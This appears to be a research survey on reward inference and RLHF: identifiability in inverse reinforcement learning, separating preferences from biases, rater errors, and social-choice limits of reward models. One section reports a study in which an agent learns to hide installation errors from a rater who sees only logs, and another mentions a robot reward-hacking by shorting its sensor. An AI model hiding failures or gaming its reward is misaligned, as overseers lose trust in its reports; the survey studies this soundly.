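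| Landing place | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Above right or below right | 1 | 2 |
| Directly above or below | 0 | 0 |
| Above left or below left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, trying to move right has an expected reward of 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to move left gives −1, and trying to move up or down gives 0. An observer therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards from any behaviour on this grid. Once the grid dries out and the agent always lands where it intends to, moving right is optimal under the first reward and moving left is optimal under the second.

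Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the environment can do a lot of damage. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Adding X to the reward for one and subtracting X from the reward for the other leaves the expected reward unchanged. If the probabilities shift to 51% and 49%, the same adjustment changes the expected reward by 0.02X, and X can be as large as you like. This is a worst case over all conceivable rewards. If engineers have good reason to think that no reward exceeds 10 in size, X can't exceed 20, and the adjustment changes the expected reward by at most 0.4.

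Changing the discount factor is just as much of a problem. With γ = 0.2, the woman would stay in the house under R, because staying is worth 1.25 and going out only 0.75. Under R′ she would go out, because going out is worth 2.25.

### Learning from a second environment

If engineers could watch her while the door is locked, or watch someone with the same wishes but less patience, they could rule out R′. Cao and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea.

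They assume an *entropy-regularised* expert, who maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + λH, where H is the entropy, or randomness, of the expert's choice in the current state and λ is how much the expert values varied choices. This expert takes every action with positive probability and better actions more often. The observer knows λ, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states, and has seen enough behaviour to know the expert's policy π exactly.

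With one expert, the reward must have the form

r(s,a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)],

where v(s) is the value of being in state s. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v will do: each choice gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. This is potential shaping again, with Φ = −v. Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for the value of each state.

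Now add a second expert with the same reward r but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. Both experts' formulas must give the same r(s,a), which yields nk equations for 2n unknown values. The reward is then identifiable up to a constant if the two environments are *value-distinguishing*. This means that the equation

w(s) − γ₁·E₁[w(s′)] = u(s) − γ₂·E₂[u(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only if w or u is constant. Roughly, no shaping that is invisible in one environment may also be invisible in the other. The leftover constant doesn't matter if the task goes on forever, although it could if the agent can end the task early, since a bonus for every step is a reason to carry on.

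Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) made the condition easy to check in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the transition matrices of the two environments. The test places I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1.

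If only the discount factor differs, it is enough to stack the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others, and check that the rank is n − 1. For the wheelchair, staying and moving have the matrices

[1 0; 0 1] and [0 1; 1 0],

where a semicolon starts a new row. Their difference is [1 −1; −1 1], which has rank 1. There are two states, so the condition holds, and watching two people with the same reward but different known discount factors would settle it.

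Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the matrix had rank 35 every time, as the condition requires. The condition also held for a 100-state grid with two levels of random movement. But a matrix can have the required rank and still be close to one of lower rank, in which case small errors in estimating the policies or transition probabilities become large errors in the reward.

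Some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many experts are observed. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes by itself. A person who enjoys sunshine and one who doesn't may act identically, because neither can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be identified up to a constant if the state includes any variable that depends only on its own past.

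Engineers who only want good behaviour in one new environment don't need to identify the reward function. Rolland and colleagues show that the learned reward is good enough there exactly when watching another expert in that environment would reveal nothing new about the reward. In a 400-state grid with wind, they couldn't identify the reward, but after four experts with different winds, further experts revealed nothing more about it. The reward they recovered produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

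This works because the agent still can't control the wind. If a future system could control it, its choices would depend on the part of the reward that the experts' behaviour never revealed.

Another way to shrink the family is to assume more about the reward. In a model of a company's investment decisions with 400 states, the rank was 552, well short of the 799 required. But when Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover the weights exactly. This approach depends on choosing the right quantities.

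These positive results are consistent with the slippery grid, because Cao's and Rolland's teams assume that both experts share a reward that depends only on the state and action. On the slippery grid, the reward depends on the landing place, so the expected reward for trying to move right may be different on dry ground. In that case, there is no single number for the method to recover. Varying only the discount factor avoids this problem, but it reveals only each action's expected reward in that one environment, so redistribution can still cause problems when the dynamics change.

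### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

All of these results assume that the observer has the right *behavioural model*, the rule connecting people's rewards to their actions. Nobody has such a model of human beings, so Skalse and Abate ask how wrong the model can be before the observer learns the wrong reward, even with unlimited data.

Some mistaken assumptions about how people choose are harmless. If an observer assumes Boltzmann rationality but has the wrong noise level, the inferred reward has the wrong scale but still ranks all policies correctly. If people follow some other rule, the observer will still learn a reward with the right optimal policies, as long as people take every action with some probability and the best actions most often. But that reward may rank the other policies wrongly. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can't rely on either result if that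 assumption is wrong.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can infer the opposite of a person's true preferences. Suppose a person can take an unskilled job now, worth 0, or train first and take a skilled job next year. Training is worth −85 and the skilled job is worth 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, training first is worth −85 + 90 = 5, so the person usually does that. The observer wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.8 and infers from the person's noisy choices that training first is better by 5. A reward of 85 for training and −100 for the skilled job fits, since 85 − 80 = 5, so the observer may conclude that the person loves training and hates skilled work. With the correct discount factor, training first is worth 85 − 90 = −5 under this reward, which makes the unskilled job the better choice.

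Skalse and Abate prove that if an observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or transition probabilities, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to have an error below 0.5. They measure the error on a scale from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1. The result holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised experts in any environment where actions make some difference to what happens next.

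One limitation of this result is that the theorem compares the true and inferred rewards under the same discount factor. If an observer also uses the wrong factor of 0.8 to optimise a policy, the calculation gives 85 − 80 = 5, and the policy trains first, as the person does. The two mistakes cancel, so the result is no obstacle to imitating people in the same environment, though it is still an obstacle to finding out what they want or using the inferred reward elsewhere.

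The other reason is that tiny mistakes do much damage only when rewards are huge. If the observer assumes 0.899 instead of 0.9, the inferred reward for the skilled job would have to be below −5,000 to reverse the recommendation. Skalse and Abate suggest considering only likely rewards, such as simple ones, which could give better guarantees. They point out that their proof that a tiny change in the observed policy can lead to a completely different reward also relies on extreme rewards, in this case ones so close to zero that the person hardly cares what happens. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong model of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model caused smaller ones.

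Engineers may be able to detect a wrong discount factor if they have enough experts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studied experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. With two experts in a toy environment, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward, unique up to a constant, that reproduced the experts' behaviour perfectly. Uniqueness therefore doesn't show that a reward is correct, and about 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

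In all three environments that Yao and colleagues tested, a reward function could fit the policies of three experts only if the assumed discount factors were the true ones. Each extra expert adds more equations than unknowns, so a false assumption is more likely to lead to a contradiction. But the researchers had the experts' exact policies. With real data, engineers have to accept an approximate fit, so more false answers will seem to fit.

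The check also assumes that each expert has a constant discount factor, but psychologists have found that people's impatience changes with the length of the delay. Engineers who try to learn both such quirks and the reward from the same behaviour must also distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make.

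## Can an observer separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and Skalse and Abate showed that small errors in this model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Learning the model from behaviour as well doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't determine both what people want and how they go wrong from behaviour alone, however much of it the observer sees.

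One of their examples is a poker game. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want Bob's money and think that her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and conclude from his confidence that his cards are better than hers. Either explanation fits the call, although the two wishes are opposites.

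### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a *planner*, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting something and doing it, including beliefs, skill, forgetfulness and bias. The person's policy is π = p(R). The observer knows π exactly and has to work out p and R.

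For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this theorem, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. The proof is short because a planner here can be any function from reward functions to policies.

Three simple pairs fit any policy:

| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing, and would call whatever she wanted |
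| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes in each state, 0 for the others | She enjoys calling for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes in each state, 0 for the others | She hates calling, and always does what she hates most |

These pairs make the same predictions about Alice, but their rewards would lead an AI playing in her place to behave very differently. The zero reward would allow it to do anything. The second would make it copy her, mistakes included, and the third would make it avoid whatever she would do.

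The sign reversal works for realistic explanations too. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. So if the data fit a person who wants R and pursues it imperfectly, they also fit a person who wants the opposite of R but mistakenly acts as if they wanted R.

### How much an AI could lose

An AI acting for Alice could try to hedge by calling with probability q and folding otherwise. Suppose calling is worth 1 and folding −1 if she wants money, and the reverse if she wants to lose. The AI's *regret*, the difference between the best possible value and the expected value it achieves, is 2(1 − q) if she wants money and 2q if she wants to lose. These add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, which is half the worst possible regret.

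The same argument works for any reward R. Let M and m be the values of the best and worst policies under R. A policy with value V under R has value −V under −R, so its regret is M − V under R and V − m under −R. These regrets add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst policy under R. The policy must therefore have at least half that regret under one of the two rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for an AI with an unreliable reward signal. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If any reading might be false, the robot can't tell whether to distrust the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes. For rewards between 0 and 1,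 the proof replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and changes the corruption so that the robot makes the same observations as before.

The bound describes the worst case. An observer who has good reason to think that Alice wants money can call and expect little regret, but that reason has to come from something other than the policy.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something.

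The shortest program for any pair that fits contains a planner and a reward, and running the planner on the reward produces π. A few more instructions turn π into the indifferent planner with a reward of zero, or into either of the other two pairs in the table. If these instructions add at most c bits, each of the three pairs is at most c bits longer than the shortest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in a pair also changes its length by at most c bits.

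This much is a theorem, but it matters only if c is small, which depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward, while every other pair needs an enormous program. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. In ordinary languages, the extra steps are short loops and minus signs, so c is plausibly small.

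Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic explanation is much longer than the three simple ones. They point out that a realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even with the order in which questions are asked. A realistic explanation would therefore contain information that isn't in the policy.

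This part is less convincing. If people's brains contain something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour might use both, and the realistic pair would be about as short as the others. But even then, simplicity wouldn't settle the sign of the reward, because a program that looks for the largest number is about as long as one that looks for the smallest. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits would favour one sign by about 1,000 to 1, but the theorem doesn't imply that the true sign has the shorter program.

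Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't help either, because no reward is simpler than zero.

### Why more environments don't help

If an observer knows a person's planner, meaning how the person turns a reward into actions, watching them in a second environment can rule out some of the rewards that fit their behaviour in the first. But when the planner is unknown, no new environment can separate a planner p and reward R from the reversed pair −p and −R, because both pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment.

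*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) considers requiring the planner, the process that turns a person's goals into actions, to work the same way across similar tasks. This excludes some contrived explanations, but a perfect maximiser of a reward function R still behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R.

Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards can't, on its own, show what she wants. If she calls only when she has the better hand, most people would conclude that she wants money. But they would be assuming that she acts sensibly when she knows the facts, which her behaviour can't prove.

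### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about people's rewards or planners that observations alone can't establish. One example, "People usually do what is good for them", rules out the reversed pair. The theorem then doesn't apply, because the observer no longer treats every function as a possible planner.

Shah and colleagues tested two such assumptions on simulated agents that moved around a grid. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged risks and some planned only a few steps ahead. The observer either assumed that the agents were close to optimal or was given the true rewards for some tasks and used them to learn how the agents planned. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural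 network. Better networks could reduce that loss, but they could not overcome the theorem.

If the observer knows the planner, only the ambiguity described in the previous section remains, and mistakes can even help the observer work out what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns which reward is larger.

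An observer who partly knows the planner can infer part of what people want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning and assumes that their average loss from mistakes shrinks to zero over time. In general, the observer can then infer which action they prefer in each state, but not how they rank the rest. Assuming Boltzmann rationality allows guarantees about the whole reward function, but it requires people to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which real people can't do.

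Another possible source of assumptions is people's judgements of one another. People constantly judge that someone has made a mistake, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. An AI could try to learn these assumptions from what people say about mistakes. But saying "that was a mistake" is also behaviour, so the AI has to assume that such statements are mostly sincere and correct. People also fail to notice some of their own biases, and some change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

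An observer could also look inside the decision-maker. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check whether she calculates her chances from her cards or from Bob's behaviour. The observer would still have to know that a variable labelled "cards" really represents cards, and this is much harder with a human brain.

Even correctly separating what people want from their mistakes doesn't settle what an AI should do. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) discusses a person who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is harmless. Should an AI help them smoke, or do what they would want if they knew the truth? *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) defends reinterpreting people's feedback where long-running experiments have shown they choose less rationally, but acknowledges the risk of paternalism.

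### Asking people to judge instead of act

RLHF doesn't require people to perform a task well. A rater who plays chess badly may still recognise that a move won the game. The theorem still applies, because a rating is an action too, and someone who wants the opposite and always misreports it could give the same ratings. But the assumption needed to rule out that explanation is weaker, since people only have to recognise good results.

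In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for being in the shower only while it is there, with a broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues assume instead that it can also learn about the shower from elsewhere, for example from a supervisor's evaluation. They show that if at most q states corrupt the robot's readings, and it can learn about each state from more than 2q states, a majority vote always gives the true reward. If only one state corrupts readings, learning about each state from three states is enough. A single state is also enough if the designers can guarantee that its readings are reliable.

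Without a limit on q, all the readings could be wrong in the same way, and the impossibility result would apply again. The limit makes sense for a sensor that fails in particular places. Everitt and colleagues accept that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions. For instance, a supervisor who overrates confident answers may do so everywhere.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

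Raters can also be wrong because they lack information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an AI agent that installs software while a human rater sees only a log. The agent first installs graphics drivers and can then stop or try to install a package called CUDA. It can also add a command that hides any error message. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. Suppose the rater considers these equally likely:

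| What happened | True total reward | Rater's estimate from the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

If half of all attempts succeed, trying openly is worth 3.5. Hiding errors is worth only 3 but looks like 4.5 to the rater, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy increases the rater's overestimation and looks better than the truly best policy. With these rewards, it happens whenever the rater thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/6.

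A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, so the agent should stop, and the rater is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater estimates it at −4.4. Trying openly is worth −2.5, which the rater estimates correctly, so the agent avoids suspicion by making an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the agent accepts a lower true reward so that the rater underestimates it less.

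They prove that these are the only two possibilities when what happened fully determines the log. Suppose a policy is optimal under the RLHF objective but not under the true one. Compared with a truly optimal policy that is not optimal under the RLHF objective, it must show at least one of the two. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so the failure comes from the objective. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same comparisons.

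Engineers could do better if they knew what the rater believes after seeing each log. Lang and colleagues put these beliefs into a matrix **B**, with a row for each log and a column for each possible history. Multiplying **B** by the list of true totals gives the rater's estimates. Another matrix, **Γ**, turns a reward for each state into a total for each history. The comparisons determine the totals up to a constant exactly when

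ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}.

The left side contains every change to the totals that could come from changing the rewards for individual states and would leave all the rater's estimates the same. If the only such change is zero, the rater's estimates determine the totals.

The CUDA example fails this condition. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the command that hides errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the comparisons fit a reward of 10 in each case, but they also fit a reward of 0 without the command and 20 with it. An AI that models the rater perfectly may therefore still learn to hide errors.

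A second example, involving a package called NumPy, meets the condition. A silent success produces the same log as not trying, but every other history has its own log. An observer can use the comparisons between those logs to work out the value of not trying, and from that the value of a silent success.

Lang and colleagues tested four cases with a simulated rater. Ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four, while a version given the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons hadn't determined the reward. They also prove that when the condition holds, sufficiently small errors in **B** cause only small errors in the inferred totals. Finding **B** is harder, since beliefs differ between people and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex computer system. Engineers could instead pay for some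 evaluations made with full information, or find a way for raters to question the AI about what it did.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Even a rater who sees everything may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often form an opinion on the spot and sometimes have none. They looked for signs of this in two existing datasets.

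In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone gave identical responses from the same model scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 cases reflected no real preference, 14 a preference constructed on the spot, 4 confusion or inattention, and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. They selected only inconsistent ratings, so these numbers don't show how common each problem is. The labels also depend on judgement, because the same scores could come from a rater with no opinion or from one who reports a real opinion carelessly.

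The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems 100 and the other version 0.

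More data averages out random inconsistency, but not systematic effects of wording. The reactor request got an average rating of 79.6 in one wording and 64.7 in the other, so engineers would have to vary the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether engineers' choice of raters matters. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

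They then simulated panels of five raters, with a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, 17 labels flipped when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and 11 flipped with only the less consistent ones. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is 11.3%, while all 28 flips together would be 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine the two comparisons.

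Either number is evidence that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered labels are closer to what people want. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, so a careful rater may get a high ratio, while someone who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 gets a low one. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, where a small shift can change the majority, so flips would probably be rarer in an ordinary dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

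Whether to filter raters at all depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. If raters stand in for the designers, the designers can overrule any judgement they disagree with. If raters provide evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, a judgement is mistaken when it departs from that fact. If raters have authority as representatives of the public, the designers can't dismiss a judgement just because they think it is wrong. Removing the less consistent half of the raters would also remove many of the more lenient ones, who are part of the public that the panel is supposed to represent in this third role.

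## Can conflicting preferences be combined into one reward?

Raters who have all the facts and make no mistakes may still disagree, because they want different things. RLHF usually pools their comparisons and fits a single reward model, which ranks the possible responses to each prompt. A voting rule similarly turns many people's rankings into one. *Social choice theory*, the mathematical study of such rules, and its impossibility results therefore apply to reward models too.

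### Arrow's theorem

By Arrow's theorem, no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet all four of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a collective ranking whatever rankings people have.
- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
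- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

The usual count of five axioms includes the requirement that the result is a ranking.

A simpler argument shows where the conflict comes from. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which three people rank red (R), green (G) and blue (B):

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
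|---|---|---|---|
| Best | R | G | B |
| Middle | B | R | G |
| Worst | G | B | R |

Two of the three people prefer R to B, two prefer B to G, and two prefer G to R. Suppose the rule must also treat all people alike and all colours alike. Given independence, it must then decide every two-to-one split the same way. If the majority wins each time, R is above B, B is above G and G is above R, which isn't a ranking. If the minority wins each time, the cycle is reversed, which isn't a ranking either.

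The remaining possibility, that every two-to-one split counts as a tie, also fails. Suppose the three rankings are R-G-B, B-R-G and R-B-G. R and B split the group two to one, as do B and G, so R ties with B and B ties with G. R must then tie with G, but all three people prefer R to G, which breaks the Pareto condition. Arrow's theorem is stronger than this result because it replaces equal treatment with the much weaker requirement that nobody is a dictator.

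In 2023, Abhilash Mishra used such theorems to argue that no democratic procedure would let RLHF align an AI system with everyone's values. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig were more cautious in 2024, noting that RLHF differs from an election in ways that affect what the theorems mean for it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, stress two differences. First, all the candidates in an election are on the ballot, while a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. Second, what matters in RLHF is the policy produced by the last stage of training, rather than the reward model's ranking.

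Arrow's theorem applies to an idealised version of RLHF, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any reward. This version accepts any set of rankings. It has no dictator, because it ignores who made each comparison, and it ranks A above B whenever everyone does. So it must violate independence, which means its ranking of A and B can depend on how people rank other responses.

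Some researchers have written that RLHF satisfies independence, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain that these researchers mean a different property with the same name, which is that adding an option doesn't change the odds between two others. The exact RLHF optimum has this property as long as the rewards stay the same. RLHF fails Arrow's independence condition because the rewards change when engineers refit them to include the new option.

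### How a reward model counts votes

The Bradley-Terry model was designed for comparisons that reflect one underlying reward. When people disagree, fitting it amounts to applying a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. The rule ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the number of pairwise comparisons each response wins across all voters and rivals.

To see why, let P(y,z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and suppose that engineers draw both responses in each comparison from the same distribution. With unlimited data, the fit chooses r to maximise the average of

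P(y,z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero, which gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y,z).

The right side is the Borda count of y, expressed as an average. The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y. This rate depends on y only through r(y) and rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

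Maura-Rivero and colleagues show how this can overrule a majority. Two people rank the colours R-G-B and three rank them B-R-G.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| R against G | 5 to 0 |
| R against B | 2 to 3 |
| B against G | 3 to 2 |

R has 7 wins, B has 6 and G has 2, so R gets the highest reward. But a majority prefers B to each of its rivals, which makes B the *Condorcet winner*. Solving the equations above gives rewards of about 1.55 for R, 1.24 for B and 0 for G. These rewards imply that 58% of people prefer R to B, but only 40% do. If the starting model gives the three colours equal probability and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1, the optimal model answers "red" about 95% of the time.

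Without G, B would beat R by three votes to two. R wins only because it is also compared with G, which everyone ranks below R. The result also depends on how often engineers sample G for comparison. In this example, R gets a higher reward than B exactly when G makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses.

This matters for language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings. Extra paraphrases of G could change which of the other two answers wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives a response less weight in the fit when there are many similar responses, so adding a near-copy hardly changes the rewards. Engineers still have to choose how to measure similarity, and the weights depend on that choice.

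Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the colour example on Gemma 2, a small language model with about 2 billion parameters. They generated 2,048 comparisons from the five voters' rankings and used them to train the model with RLHF, with no KL penalty. The model answered "red" almost every time. When they removed green from the options, it switched to "blue".

Whether R is the wrong answer depends on the true objective. Nobody ranks R last, while two of the five people rank B last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours widely acceptable responses over divisive ones, which its defenders see as a strength and its critics as a bias towards blandness. R may also give higher average utility if the three B supporters would be almost as happy with it. The comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so any rule based on them can miss the response with the highest average utility.

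### Majorities that go round in circles

In the five-voter example, some reward functions agree with every majority, such as 2 for B, 1 for R and 0 for G, but the Bradley-Terry fit isn't one of them. With Ana, Bob and Carla, there is no such reward function, because R would need a higher reward than B, B than G, and G than R. Their preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the three groups needn't be equal in size. The cycle appears whenever each of these three rankings is held by less than half the population.

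Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, assuming no exact ties, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The colours example shows why a cycle rules out such a reward function. If there are no cycles, the majority preferences put the responses in a single order, and any rewards that follow this order agree with every majority.

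They then ask how likely cycles are. In their *Luce model*, every response has a positive weight λ. Each rater forms a ranking by drawing responses one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to the weights of those that remain. If there are at least three raters and all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the probability of a cycle among n responses is at least

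1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the bounds and the number of raters. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

That conclusion goes further than the theorem. In the Luce model, the probability that a rater places response i above response j is

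λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ) = σ(log λᵢ − log λⱼ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log λ. A reward function therefore perfectly represents the preferences of the population from which the raters come, and those preferences contain no cycles. Cycles appear only because a small panel can get a close majority wrong. If one response has 1.2 times the weight of another, about 55% of the population prefers it, but a panel of five will vote against it 42% of the time. A panel of 1,001 will vote against it about 0.2% of the time. With many responses and few raters, enough of these mistakes occur to produce a cycle.

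In this report's terms, such cycles are estimation error, because they disappear with enough raters unless some weights are exactly equal. They would be an objective-level failure only if the panel were the group whose wishes count, such as a committee of five. A cycle in the whole population, like the one with three equal groups, remains no matter how many people engineers ask. The Luce model rules out population-wide cycles, so it can't show how common they are.

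*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) describes the same effect in simulated elections where voters prefer candidates close to their own position. If voters' positions follow a normal distribution, an infinitely large electorate never produces a cycle, but small samples from it do. Cycles in real elections are also much more common among small groups of voters.

### How common are cycles?

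Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu, Long and colleagues chose at random what share of a population holds each ranking, and about 6% of the populations generated this way had a cycle. Real people's opinions are not random like this, so data from real people are a better guide to how often cycles occur.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of its elections. Another 8% had an option that tied with at least one rival and lost to none. In the remaining 6% or so, every option lost to at least one rival by majority vote. The figures varied a lot between datasets, and only 37% of the elections that ranked cities had a Condorcet winner. An election with a Condorcet winner can still have a cycle among the other options, so these figures are not an exact count of cycles.

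When a Condorcet winner existed, the voting rules in the study usually chose it. Borda did worst on the Formula 1 data, but even there it chose the Condorcet winner 77% of the time. In these elections, then, Borda sometimes conflicted with the majority but usually agreed with it.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a much higher figure for votes in which the voters were measures of performance, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and the candidates were language models answering test questions. Cycles appeared in 51 of the test's 57 subjects. But the search covered every set of three measures and every set of three models, and one cycle was enough for a subject to count. Accuracy and speed also conflict more reliably than people's preferences do.

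None of these figures is about people comparing chatbot responses. Such figures would be hard to get from ordinary RLHF data, because few people compare the same pair and few responses appear in enough pairs to form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) points out that a reward model may also hide a cycle by treating different responses as the same.

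### When a reward model ignores a unanimous vote

So far the reward model could give every response its own reward. Real reward models calculate rewards from features of the response, so that they can also score new ones. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of features and each person's preferences follow such a sum too. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of convex losses, can break two axioms:

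- *Pareto optimality*: if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some available reward function agrees with every majority, the fitted one does too.

The five-voter example showed how the second can fail. The failure of Pareto optimality is more surprising because every standard voting rule satisfies it.

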